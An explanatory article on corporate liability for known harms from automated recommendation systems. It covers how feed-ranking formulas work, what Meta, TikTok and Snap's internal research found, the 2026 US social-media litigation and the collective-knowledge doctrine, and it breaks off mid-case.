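# Corporate liability when a company's research finds a harm and its automated systems keep causing it

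## How can a company know of a harm its own system keeps causing?

Companies that run social media feeds, recommendation services and chatbots often employ researchers to study how those products affect their users. Sometimes the researchers find that a product hurts some users, and the product goes on hurting them. The law of corporate liability for known harms determines whether the company must compensate those users, pay penalties to a government, or change the product. No single statute covers this, so judges and lawyers draw on negligence, product liability, consumer protection, securities and criminal law. In the United States, they have recently done much of this in lawsuits against social media companies.

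Typically, a research team surveys teenagers, finds that a certain kind of post makes some of them feel worse, and presents a report. Another team maintains the program that chooses which posts each user sees, based on what will keep the user on longest. If nobody changes the program's formula after the presentation, it keeps choosing posts the same way. This can happen without anyone disbelieving the report, hiding it, or deciding that the harm is acceptable. But someone may also have read the report and chosen to leave the formula alone, and the two cases look much the same from outside. Real companies have had such harm findings (results of their own research, testing or monitoring that a product hurts some users), and much of the litigation is about which of the two happened.

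### How the system picks a post

A program like this is an optimizer, an automated system that picks whichever of many options scores highest on a set measure, called its objective. In a feed-ranking system, the options are posts, and the objective is usually a forecast of how the user will react to them.

Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* (June 2026 version) describes how Instagram chooses posts for a user's feed. The system gathers posts from the accounts the user follows and removes those that break the platform's rules. A lightweight model cuts the rest to about 700. The system then scores about 500 posts and ranks them, using predictions about that user. Meta lists ten of these predictions, including how long the user will spend on the post, whether they will send it to somebody, and how likely the first post is to keep them in the feed for the rest of the session. None of the ten is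 a prediction that the post will harm the user, but Meta presents the list as partial and also applies what it calls integrity processes to hold back problematic content.

Recommendation systems forecast clicks and time spent, although the company cares about revenue or whether users are still around next year. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that nobody has a good way to connect one choice of post, for one user at one moment, to its long-term results. Engagement, meaning any score built from the user's moment-to-moment actions, provides feedback on every post, so engineers knowingly use it as a stand-in for the larger goals.

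The predictions then have to become one number. The usual method is a weighted sum:

score = (weight 1 × prediction 1) + (weight 2 × prediction 2) + …

The company sets the weights that the system applies to its predictions. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, describes a weighted sum of this kind as the typical core of a ranking system, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that walks through the code X has published, counts about sixty predictions per post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, and each second of viewing 0.004. The like and reply weights multiply the predicted chance that this particular viewer will like or reply, not the number of likes or replies the post already has.

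Unless a separate filter catches a post, anything the company has learned about it affects who sees it only through the post's score. That is the part that matters for liability, and it holds even though "the highest score wins" is a simplification. Real feeds also spread out posts by the same author, for instance. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reconstructs X's ranker as combining four predictions into one score, with a post's exposure rising in proportion to that score up to a ceiling of 50,000 views.

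Engineers change the formula through A/B tests. They give a new version to a random group of users, leave the others on the old one, and compare the two groups on metrics they chose beforehand. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can be "maximising" something at four levels: the goals of the whole company (say, daily active users), the goals a team pursues over six to twelve months, the metrics that decide whether a change launches after a test of a week or two, and the terms in the ranking formula. This distinction will matter in court because a company can truthfully list its users' well-being among its goals and have no term for it in the formula.

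Short tests are also biased towards changes that raise activity at first. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, the parts of the score that push down things like clickbait. After a month those users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions. After two years they were less active. A two-week test would presumably have favoured the feed with fewer quality terms.

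Harm is even harder to detect this way. In the experiments that Cunningham and colleagues collected, ranking changes typically moved broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, which takes an enormous sample to detect. They warn that this doesn't prove feeds have no effect on people, partly because a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Averages tend to hide harm that affects only some users. Diet videos, for example, are harmless to most viewers but may be very bad for someone with an eating disorder.

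### Two posts

Suppose the system is choosing between two posts for one slot. It predicts that post A will hold the user for 4 minutes, with a 20% chance of a bad experience as the research team defined it. It predicts 3 minutes for post B, with a 2% chance. If the objective is time alone, the system shows post A because the chance of a bad experience isn't part of the calculation.

Now an engineer adds a constraint, which is a limit or penalty that stops or discourages an optimizer from choosing certain options however well they score otherwise. Take a penalty first. The penalty weight, written λ, is the number of minutes the system subtracts per unit of probability:

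score = predicted minutes − λ × chance of a bad experience

| Rule | Post A | Post B | Post shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only (λ = 0) | 4.0 | 3.0 | A |
| Penalty, λ = 3 | 3.4 | 2.94 | A |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | 2.0 | 2.8 | B |
| Hard cap: no post above 5% | barred | 3.0 | B |

The two posts tie when 4 − 0.2λ = 3 − 0.02λ, which gives λ = 1/0.18, or about 5.6. A ranks first at any penalty below that.

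In the row with λ = 3, the company has changed its code, and a spokesperson could truthfully say that the ranking takes bad experiences into account. But the user still sees post A. Across a million users, A causes about 200,000 bad experiences, while B would have caused about 20,000.

Even a weak penalty can change the outcome, provided λ is larger than the gap in minutes divided by the gap in probability. If post B had been good for 3.6 minutes, the threshold would have been 0.4/0.18, or about 2.2, and a λ of 3 would have been enough. Nobody can tell from the weight alone whether the penalty made a difference, so somebody has to run the feed with and without it and compare the results. The effects can also be out of proportion to the size of the change. In a toy simulation by the Knight First Amendment Institute, making users 10% less likely to see a post barely changed how far it spread,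 while making them 20% less likely cut its reach tenfold.

λ is really an exchange rate. A value of 10 means that one certain bad experience weighs as much as ten minutes of viewing. Either somebody picks that number or nobody does, in which case it is zero.

A long enough predicted time can also outweigh a penalty. At λ = 10, post A ranks first again once its predicted time passes 4.8 minutes. Predicted time can't outweigh a hard cap, but the cap relies on *predicted* risk. If the model predicts a 4% risk for A when the true risk is 20%, A gets through. Such errors are probably common. One platform told the workshop that its models of how users would answer survey questions about a post typically reached a correlation of around 0.2 with the real answers.

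### Where a finding can end up

In the example, someone got as far as editing the formula. Many things can happen to a finding of harm before that. In the simplest case, it stays in a report nobody acts on, so λ is still zero even though the researchers know about the harm.

The company may instead build a tool that users can switch on. Instagram's feed has several, such as muting an account, hiding a post or switching to newest-first order. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that ranking controls other than following accounts reach at most a few percent of users. The clearest figures come from a 2021 internal Meta document, which Massachusetts quoted in a lawsuit, about an option to hide like counts on posts. Only 0.72% of users turned it on themselves, while 35% left it on when it was on by default. An optional tool leaves the system's objective unchanged for everyone who doesn't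 use it, and the number of people who don't use it depends on the default.

A third possibility is that the company tracks the harm as a metric when it tests changes. It can then block a new version that would make the harm worse, if the test is large enough to detect the difference. This does little about the harm that the existing formula already causes, because the test measures only how the new version differs from that formula. Somebody has to propose a fix, which is then judged on the other launch metrics as well. Replacing post A with post B, for example, reduces viewing time by a quarter.

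A ranking score can also include penalties, and some of those in X's formula are large. JOPR lists a weight of −234 for the predicted chance that a viewer will report a post, so by arithmetic alone a 1-in-468 chance of a report cancels a certain like. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* adds that predicted blocks and mutes count against a post too. These penalties may not capture the harm described in a research report. A teenager who feels worse after looking at a friend's holiday photos, for example, has no reason to report them. Still, penalties can work, and a 2022 analysis found 8–10% less of what Facebook called viral inflammatory content when the company added a prediction of negative feedback to its ranking. Removing a reward can serve the same purpose. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise political posts in the feed.

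The last place is a hard limit. X has a separate visibility system that can show a post, put it behind a warning screen or drop it, regardless of how well the post scored. Somebody still decides where the limit applies, and by JOPR's count, 26 of the checks don't apply when the viewer follows the author. Platforms tend to use limits and penalties together. Meta's *Explaining ranking* describes both removing and ranking lower the content that the company's models predict to be objectionable.

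### What "knowing" means in law

Lawyers distinguish several states of mind that a defendant company can have, and some are easier to prove than others.

Actual knowledge is what a person or company really knew. The researcher who measured the 20% has actual knowledge of it. Constructive knowledge is what a person or company should have known with reasonable care, and courts treat the defendant as having known it. An engineer on the ranking team who never opened the report may well have constructive knowledge of its contents, if a careful engineer would have looked. A company knows things only through its people, and courts disagree about whether they may combine what different employees knew (the doctrine of collective knowledge).

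Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken, and it doesn't require awareness of the danger. Recklessness means knowing of a serious and unjustified risk and going ahead anyway. A manager who reads the 20% figure, asks about a fix, learns that it would mean losing a minute per user, and leaves the penalty at zero starts to look reckless, though the manager's lawyer would dispute how serious the harm was and how good the survey was.

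Intent means acting in order to bring about a result. In much of US injury law, it also covers acting with the knowledge that the result is practically certain. A company presumably doesn't want teenagers to feel bad; it wants them to spend time on its platform. The second kind of intent is harder to rule out, because a company that shows a post to a million people can be quite sure that some of them will have a bad experience. But if that were enough for intent, every carmaker would intend road deaths. Courts have generally been reluctant to call it intent when nobody can tell in advance which people will be harmed.

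What a plaintiff has to prove depends on the claim. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff has to show that the company owed its users care, failed to take it, and caused an injury as a result. It is enough that the company should have known of the harm (constructive knowledge), so a research finding of harm is strong evidence, but the plaintiff could in principle win without one. The finding isn't enough on its own either, because a survey in which 20% of viewers felt worse, for example, doesn't prove that the feed made this particular plaintiff ill.

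Product liability is the responsibility of makers and sellers for dangerous products. In a design defect claim, the plaintiff argues that the product was unreasonably dangerous as designed and that a safer design was available. That safer design might be the same feed with λ at 10. In many states this claim depends more on the product than on what anyone at the company was thinking. Knowledge matters more in a failure to warn claim, where the plaintiff argues that the maker knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users.

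Consumer deception claims depend on the difference between what a company told the public and what was true. Governments bring many of these claims, and under many of the statutes they don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, though a deliberate violation can bring a larger penalty. These claims don't fit the problem of the unchanged formula well, because a company could in principle leave λ at zero, be completely candid about it, and not be liable for deception.

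In a securities fraud case, investors claim that the company misled them about something that mattered to the value of their shares. They have to prove scienter, which means intent or recklessness. Prosecutors in a criminal case usually have to prove intent, knowledge or recklessness beyond reasonable doubt, although some regulatory offences require less.

Plaintiffs who could win on constructive knowledge often work hard to prove that executives actually knew. One reason is punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish especially blameworthy conduct. Ordinary carelessness is generally not enough to get them.

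### The three sets of cases

Most of the recent US law on these questions comes from three sets of cases. The largest is a multidistrict litigation before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in federal court in Oakland, California. This procedure puts similar federal lawsuits from around the country before one judge for the stages before trial. According to Bansal (2026), in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, the litigation has gathered thousands of cases since 2022, and one allegation is that Meta designed its apps to keep minors hooked despite what it knew from its own researchers. In August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey became the first of 29 states to take Meta to trial there, with a jury whose role was only to advise the judge. By early September, Meta and the 29 states had reached a $17.1 billion settlement, according to Law360's *In re* page on the litigation.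 School districts are also suing, and Law360's *TikTok Backs School District In MDL Trial Witness Fight* shows that in November 2026 they were still arguing over witnesses for an upcoming bellwether trial, a test case that goes first to show how a large group of similar cases may go.

The state-court counterpart is in Los Angeles, under Judge Carolyn Kuhl. Tech Policy Press describes this coordinated proceeding as California's version of multidistrict litigation, and the defendants are again Meta, Snap, TikTok and Google's YouTube. Lawyers and reporters often refer to the two proceedings only by docket number. *Landmark 2026 Social Media Cases* (2026), a fact sheet from the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, lists them as MDL 3047 for Oakland and JCCP 5255 for Los Angeles.

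The first Los Angeles trial concerned a woman who had used the platforms as a child. Snap and TikTok settled shortly before it began. On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google liable and awarded $6 million, and in June a judge refused them a new trial, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta, Google and others lawsuits re minors social media addiction, USA*. Both companies have said they will appeal. The second trial ended without a verdict. Snap settled with the two teenage plaintiffs in early November, after Meta, TikTok and YouTube had already done so, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

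The third case is New Mexico's against Meta, in the state's own courts. It is separate from the case in Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*, which concerned what Meta told the public about data privacy. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reports that a jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta for hiding the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused, and that a judge added another $567 million in August 2026. The judge ruled that Meta had helped fuel the state's youth mental health crisis, and the second sum was for that harm. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) says the money will go to treatment and prevention programs.

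## What did the companies' research find, and what happened to it?

Most of what outsiders know about this research comes from internal documents that were leaked or obtained through lawsuits. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave a large set of them to Congress and the press. Plaintiffs have since obtained many more through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records. Hundreds of those appear in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), which six school districts filed in the Oakland litigation that November to persuade the judge not to end their cases before trial.

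The districts' lawyers wrote their filing to win, and they often quote a few words from a long chat. Meta has replied that the claims rely on selective interpretations of its documents, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk accuses Meta of leniency after court filings reveal 17-strike threshold* (2025). That objection matters, but a percentage with a sample size is harder to take out of context than a remark to a colleague. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) carry more weight, because Meta could answer the evidence at trial before the judge wrote them.

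### What the ranking formulas rewarded

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning posts that friends and family would discuss instead of scrolling past. Its engineers gave a post one point for each like, five for each emoji reaction or plain reshare, and 30 for each substantial comment, as Hagey and Horwitz reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents. Posts that started arguments scored well because arguments produce a lot of comments.

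Data scientists at Facebook found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They proposed removing the boost that the ranking system gave to posts predicted to set off long chains of reshares. Facebook made that change for civic and health posts in spring 2020. A colleague who had discussed it with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, reported that Zuckerberg wouldn't apply it more widely if it greatly reduced interactions.

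The angry-face reaction is a clearer case. In a message that the districts quote, one employee pointed out that Facebook gave the reaction four times the weight of a like, even though Zuckerberg had suggested it was a reasonable way to show dislike. Suppose that 10% of viewers would react angrily to a provocative post and 2% would like it, while 30% would like a pleasant one. With an anger weight of 4, the provocative post scores 0.42 and the pleasant one 0.30. With a weight of zero, the provocative post's score falls to 0.02 and the pleasant one's stays at 0.30.

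Facebook lowered the weight of the angry reaction from five to four in 2018, to 1.5 in 2020 and to zero that September, according to Merrill and Oremus in *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (2021), an article for The Washington Post. Company data scientists then found that users were seeing less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were no less active. In this case Facebook did apply a finding to its formula, about three years after it first chose the weight.

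The evidence about teenagers is more indirect. Meta's researchers reported that bullying, self-injury and violent content were each more than twice as prevalent for teens as for the average user. An employee concluded that optimising for sessions, meaning visits to the app, "just naturally distributes more harm to teenagers". The figures don't prove this, because teenagers may also have friends who post more of this material, or may look for it themselves. The New Mexico court cited a June 2023 presentation in which researchers wrote that teens had worse experiences than adults and that engagement terms had an especially large influence on how teens' feeds were ranked. This is consistent with the employee's explanation, but testing it would require a comparison group of teenagers whose feed used a different formula.

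Meta limits how much a ranking change may worsen its safety metrics. According to the districts' brief, one technical document set the limit at 0.24% for teenagers and 0.1% for the general population. The limit for teenagers might be looser because estimates for a smaller group are noisier. But it allows changes that are worse for teenagers than Meta would accept for users in general, and Meta's expert agreed it was plausible that this protected teens less than it should.

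Some harm comes from a run of posts, none of which is a problem alone. Meta's ranking scores each post separately, so a teenage girl can get a whole screen of dieting tips without any of them breaking a rule. A hard cap like the one in the two-post example wouldn't help, since every post would pass it. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, testified that the company hadn't done enough work on this problem, partly for lack of staff. Meta's employees knew of a possible remedy, listwise optimisation, which scores a set of posts together, and they wrote that Baidu and Alibaba had used it successfully.

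### What users told the researchers

In the best-known finding from the 2021 disclosures, Instagram's researchers wrote of a survey of 22,410 users that Instagram makes body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. According to another presentation in the districts' brief, 32% of teen girls said Instagram made things worse when they were already unhappy with their bodies. This more careful figure seems to be a share of the girls who already felt bad, so applying it to all girls would be a mistake.

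The girls were also judging the cause for themselves, so the survey measured what they blamed, which may not have been the actual cause. A girl who sleeps badly, has fallen out with her friends and spends hours on Instagram may not know which of these is making her miserable.

Meta's head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, replied in September 2021 that some of the work relied on input from only 40 teenagers. That objection is fair for the interview studies, such as one from 2019 in which a researcher spoke to 24 heavy Facebook users, but not for the larger surveys. One survey of 2,503 users was meant to have a representative sample of 13- to 17-year-olds. One in five teens in it said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Of the teens who had felt unattractive, 41% said the feeling started on Instagram, and 6% of those who had wanted to kill themselves said that feeling started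 there.

The survey results vary a lot with the question asked. In a survey of over 50,000 people, 48% of teen girls said they often or always compared their appearance with others' on Instagram. In another survey, of 100,000 people of all ages, about one in ten said they often or always experienced *negative* comparison. Both figures are plausible, and a lawyer can choose which to cite.

Meta's estimates of what it called problematic use also varied between surveys. In 2018 researchers surveyed 20,000 US Facebook users and matched their answers to a month of data on their activity. They put severe problematic use at 3.1% and mild at 55%. A year later they changed the questions to follow the format of mental health assessments, surveyed 42,000 people in several countries and put problematic use at 12.5%. Meta's definition covered people who reported, "very often" or "all the time", both guilt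 about their use or a lack of control over it, and damage to their sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity.

Meta publicly gave 3.1% as an upper bound, which the districts call false. The figure is defensible only if "problematic" means the severe kind, and even then the 2019 result should have made the company doubt it. Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, had received the 2018 results. In April 2019 an executive cited those results when asking Zuckerberg for 24 more staff to work on well-being. Zuckerberg didn't answer. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that he didn't see Instagram funding the extra staff any time soon, and the team had to manage with the people it had.

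### Project Mercury

In late 2019, Meta planned an experiment called Project Mercury with the survey firm Nielsen. It would ask a randomly chosen group of people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, then compare them with people who kept using the apps, based on surveys and data from the apps and their phones. Choosing the group at random can show whether the apps cause a change in people, which can't be learned just by asking them.

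In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then halted the project. It was later accused in court filings of burying the evidence, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). HackerNoon's *Meta Accused of Burying Research That Linked Facebook Usage to Teen Depression* reports that Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed.

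The flaw that Meta's staff discussed at the time was that bad press might have biased the participants' answers. This is possible because people know whether they have quit Facebook, and someone who has read that it's bad for them may expect to feel better and then say so. But every study of this kind has the same flaw, and Meta presumably knew that before hiring Nielsen. Nick Clegg, a senior executive, asked colleagues whether bad press could really explain the whole effect. Another employee worried that Meta would look like a tobacco company if the results leaked.

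The districts give neither the number of people in the pilot nor the size of the effect. The best comparison for the effect size is a pair of much larger randomised experiments run before the 2020 US election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). People who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for only one week. The figure for Instagram was 0.041. An improvement of 0.060 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. These experiments support the direction of Mercury's result, and the average effect is probably small, though an average can hide a large effect on a few people.

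In December 2020, US senators asked Facebook in writing whether it could determine if greater use among teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression or anxiety. Facebook answered only "No," which the districts call a lie. The pilot in which people quit for a week didn't measure correlation among teenage girls, but Facebook mentioned neither the pilot nor the 2019 report from Instagram's researchers that young people blamed the app for their anxiety and depression.

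### Hiding the likes, and other proposed fixes

Researchers at Instagram believed that visible like counts drove people to compare themselves with others. In 2019 Mosseri announced that Instagram would test hiding them, a project called Daisy internally. In the tests, teens and adults compared likes less often, and the researchers judged that the change made people significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves. Hiding the counts also reduced advertising revenue by 1% and time spent by 0.29%.

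Zuckerberg was unconvinced that hiding the counts for everyone would be good overall. He may have been right to question the evidence, because the researchers relied partly on other studies to connect comparing likes less often with better mental health. Even so, few findings in the record come with both an experiment and a working fix. Meta shelved the change in 2020 and released it in 2021 as the optional setting that 0.72% of users turned on. Among young users, the figure was 3.48% between January 2023 and March 2025. One employee wrote that they doubted any broad change for well-being could ship if Daisy couldn't. PPC Land (2026) reports that the New Mexico court has ordered Meta to hide like counts by default for minors in that state.

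Daisy changed what users saw on a post but didn't change which posts Instagram showed them. Another project tried to do that. Researchers worked on a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, to identify posts likely to make people feel bad about their looks. They found that for 10% of teenagers, such posts made up 57% of the recommendations in Explore, the part of Instagram that suggests posts from strangers. Instagram could have used the classifier to constrain the recommender, keeping these posts from the teenagers most at risk. A former employee testified that Mosseri didn't approve it, and the data scientist and data engineer on the project left.

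The districts offer the episode as evidence of what Meta knew. They say they are not asking the court to hold the company liable for failing to detect and remove those posts. They make this distinction because Section 230, a 1996 US statute, bars treating online services as the publisher of what others post.

In October 2019 Meta temporarily banned filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It consulted 18 outside experts, most of whom recommended keeping the ban. In May 2020 Zuckerberg decided to allow the filters but keep them out of the gallery where Instagram promotes effects. Staff had listed the likely reduction in growth among the main considerations. An executive whose daughter had been in hospital partly for body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance, wrote to tell him the decision was wrong.

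### Béjar's figures

Arturo Béjar ran Facebook's Protect and Care engineering team until 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021. In October 2021 he wrote to Zuckerberg that 51% of Instagram users said they'd had a bad or harmful experience in the previous seven days, and that 39.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had experienced negative comparison. He described possible solutions and asked for the work to be funded and prioritized. Zuckerberg didn't reply, according to the districts' brief.

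In a survey that year of nearly 250,000 Instagram users, 13% of 13- to 15-year-olds said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the past week. In the same age group, 8.4% said they had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to, compared with 6.7% of users of all ages. Some people may have misremembered the week, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, but the person who receives an advance is the best judge of whether it was unwanted.

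Meta's public reports gave a far smaller number. They estimated that at most 0.05% of content broke its rules on suicide and self-harm. The districts present the gap as deception, but both numbers could be right, because one is a share of content and the other is a share of people. If 0.05% of the posts that people view break the rules, and those posts are spread evenly, then someone who views *n* posts in a week has this chance of seeing at least one:

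1 − (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ

For *n* = 139, that comes to 6.7%. Many users look at more posts than that in a day. The survey also counted posts that upset people without breaking a rule. So the public figure wasn't necessarily false, but it was nearly useless to a parent who wanted to know how likely a child was to see such a post. The New Mexico judge found that reports of this kind did not adequately disclose the risks to young users.

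Béjar also testified that only 1% of people who have a bad experience on Instagram finish reporting it. This matters for the penalties described earlier because a ranking system that learns from users' reports would miss most of what the survey found.

### Recommending children to strangers

Instagram and Facebook also recommend accounts to follow or befriend. In June 2019 Meta tested what happened to users who followed children's accounts, and found that Instagram recommended similar accounts to them and showed them photos of teenagers in Explore. In the document describing this test, staff also reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to groomers, adults who befriend children to abuse them, were teens. The New Mexico court gave no comparable figure for ordinary adults, so the 26% alone doesn't show how strongly the system steered groomers towards teenagers. The test is better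 evidence of how the system led groomers to them. Béjar told the court that the product is good at connecting people with their interests, including when the interest is little girls.

The court also cited an October 2020 chat in which an employee wrote that People You May Know, Facebook's feature for suggesting friends, was responsible for 80% of "violating adult/minor connections". The figure came with no method, so it is weak evidence on its own, but later documents in the districts' brief describe the same problem. An internal audit in 2022 found that Instagram had recommended 1.4 million potentially dangerous accounts to teenagers in a single day. Employees also acknowledged that, as late as 2023, People You May Know was still recommending minors to potentially suspicious adults and those adults to minors.

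In July 2020, a Meta employee asked in a chat what the company was doing about grooming. A colleague answered "somewhere between zero and negligible" and added that child safety was "an explicit non-goal this half" (Fortune, 2024, citing New Mexico's complaint). "Non-goal" is probably planning jargon for something a team has decided not to staff for six months, which makes the remark less callous but still a record of a decision.

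The main proposed fix was to make teenagers' accounts private by default. Almost all participants in 2019 interviews in Los Angeles thought younger users should start with private accounts. Meta's growth team estimated that the company would lose 1.5 million monthly teen users a year if it made the change, and in April 2020 managers kept the existing defaults. That August the policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching it. Only the growth team objected, forecasting a 2.2% loss of daily teen users within five years, and Meta didn't launch it.

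Meta estimated that private accounts would have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages. The districts multiply this by 365 to claim 1.9 billion unwanted interactions between adults and minors during a year of delay. Their lawyers' total assumes that Meta's daily estimate held for the whole year.

In March 2021 Instagram began to preselect the private option for new users under 16 and announced that it would restrict people over 19 from messaging minors. In February 2022 half of the message requests that teenagers received still came from adults, partly because the restriction didn't cover senders whose age Meta couldn't predict.

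Meta launched Teen Accounts in September 2024, which also made existing teenagers' accounts private. It extended them to Facebook and Messenger in April 2025, according to PPC Land. Researchers had wanted this kind of change to the default since 2019, but it is less clear how well it works. The districts say discovery closed too early for them to find out. By one of Meta's internal estimates, 30–40% of teenagers had registered as adults, so they wouldn't get the protections unless Meta worked out their real age.

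### Late nights and notifications

"Late Night Use", an August 2022 presentation at Meta, reported that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviours associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it late at night at times likely to displace sleep. The New Mexico court relied on both figures. They are based on what teenagers did in the app, so they don't depend on memory, but a teenager can behave like people who say they've lost control without having lost it. For the same reason, the 18.3% doesn't show a rise from the 12.5% in the 2019 Facebook survey.

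Notifications were one obvious cause to address. The districts report, from another internal presentation, that two thirds of the teens with problematic late-night use had started a session from a notification. Meta's safety teams had been proposing quiet modes since 2017. Instagram launched one in 2023 as an optional setting, and 0.26% of its users turned it on. An optional reminder to take a break, launched in 2021, had 0.45% take-up. The team behind the reminder wanted to test it as a default for new teens, but couldn't, because managers thought they could never withdraw a default without looking bad.

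### TikTok and Snap

TikTok's Trust & Safety team wrote in 2021 that compulsive use of the app was "rampant" and that it correlated with anxiety and with losses of memory and empathy. This correlation could arise because TikTok makes people anxious, because anxious people use TikTok more, or both. The team also found that the belief that TikTok was addictive put its users off more than anything else.

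That gave TikTok a reason to build screen-time tools even if nobody used the app any less. Its planners wrote that their goal was not to reduce time spent. They set a limit on how much any such tool could reduce use, but the number is redacted in the public version of the brief. When Trust & Safety proposed a hard cap for teenagers in late 2022, the government relations team argued for a default limit that teens could turn off. In 2023, TikTok introduced a 60-minute limit that teenagers can get past by typing a four-digit code.

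In TikTok's own tests, the time-limit tool reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr reported this for NPR in *TikTok Executives Know About App's Effect on Teens, Lawsuit Documents Allege* (2024), using a Kentucky complaint with faulty redactions. TikTok replied that the complaint cherry-picked quotations and took old documents out of context, and it listed default screen-time limits among its safeguards. This is the weakest of the companies' replies, because TikTok's own tests had found that the safeguard barely reduced use.

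TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, could build a firmer limit. On Douyin, the Chinese version of the app, verified users under 14 get 40 minutes a day and can't use it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Chinese regulators have pushed for limits on children's screen time, so Douyin is weaker evidence that ByteDance would choose to set such a limit unprompted.

New Mexico's 2024 complaint against Snap quotes employees discussing roughly 10,000 user reports each month of sextortion (blackmail with a threat to release sexual images). The employees thought this was probably a small fraction of the total. The figure is a count of reports with no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the abuse Snapchat's design caused. Snap replied that it had deliberately made it hard for strangers to find minors on the app. But in the Meta case, New Mexico's representative testified that Snapchat was the main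 platform criminals used for sextortion.

### What happened to each finding

| Finding | Who received it | Decision | Effect on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshared posts carried more misinformation and violence | Zuckerberg | Changed for civic and health posts in 2020, not more widely | Partial change to the formula |
| Angry reactions pushed up posts that people disliked | Facebook's ranking staff | Weight cut in steps, 2018–2020 | Weight fell to zero |
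| 3.1% severe problematic use (2018 survey) | Zuckerberg, Sandberg | Request for 24 more staff refused | None reported |
| Hiding like counts reduced comparison (experiment) | Mosseri, Zuckerberg | Shelved in 2020, optional from 2021 | None on ranking; counts hidden for the few who opted in |
| 57% of Explore recommendations to some teens likely to worsen how they felt about their looks | Mosseri | Classifier not approved | None |
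| A week off Facebook improved mood (Mercury pilot) | Clegg and research staff | Study halted | None |
| 51% had a bad experience within a week | Zuckerberg | No reply to Béjar | None reported |
| Private accounts would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day | Meta's senior managers | Refused in 2020, partly adopted in 2021 | Private default for all teen accounts by the end of 2024 |
| 26% of the people recommended to groomers were teens | Meta staff; executives not identified | No fix identified at the time | Similar recommendations still occurring in 2023 |
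| 18.3% of teens showed signs of problematic use | Meta staff; executives not identified | Optional quiet mode in 2023 | Notifications unchanged for more than 99% of users |
| TikTok's time limit reduced use by 1.5 minutes a day | TikTok staff; executives not identified | Limit kept, with a code to bypass it | Almost none |

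## When does a company know what its employees know?

Some of the harm findings at Meta and TikTok reached senior executives, and others apparently stopped with the staff who produced them. Legally, the company usually knows about both, because courts treat what an employee learns on the job as the company's knowledge, even if the employee told no one. This is called imputation.

An employee's knowledge counts as the company's only if she gained it through her job. If a data scientist hears from her daughter that an app keeps teenagers up at night, her employer probably doesn't know it, but it does if she measures the effect in a survey for work. Courts impute acts in much the same way, so a company answers for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. In 1909, in a case about a railroad that paid illegal rebates, the US Supreme Court held that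 a corporation can commit a crime, which English law had once denied. *Prosecuting the Corporate Mind* (Crudo and Schalkwyk, 2017) explains the Court's reasoning that a company acts through its agents, so their purposes are also its own.

This works well enough when one employee knows everything that matters. But suppose a researcher at a social media company finds that diet videos make a fifth of teenage viewers feel worse. An engineer on another team knows that the feed ranks videos by predicted viewing time alone, and that diet videos score well. An executive who knows neither fact tells the public that the feed doesn't favour videos that make teenagers feel worse. The statement is false, but nobody at the company knows enough to see that. Under the doctrine of collective knowledge, the company is still treated as knowing it, because the doctrine attributes to the company the sum of what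 its employees know. Courts disagree about when to apply the doctrine and, more importantly, about what it can be used to prove.

### The bank and its good customer

The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston. James McDonough was a regular customer at one of the bank's branches. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, he handed a teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash in a single bundle.

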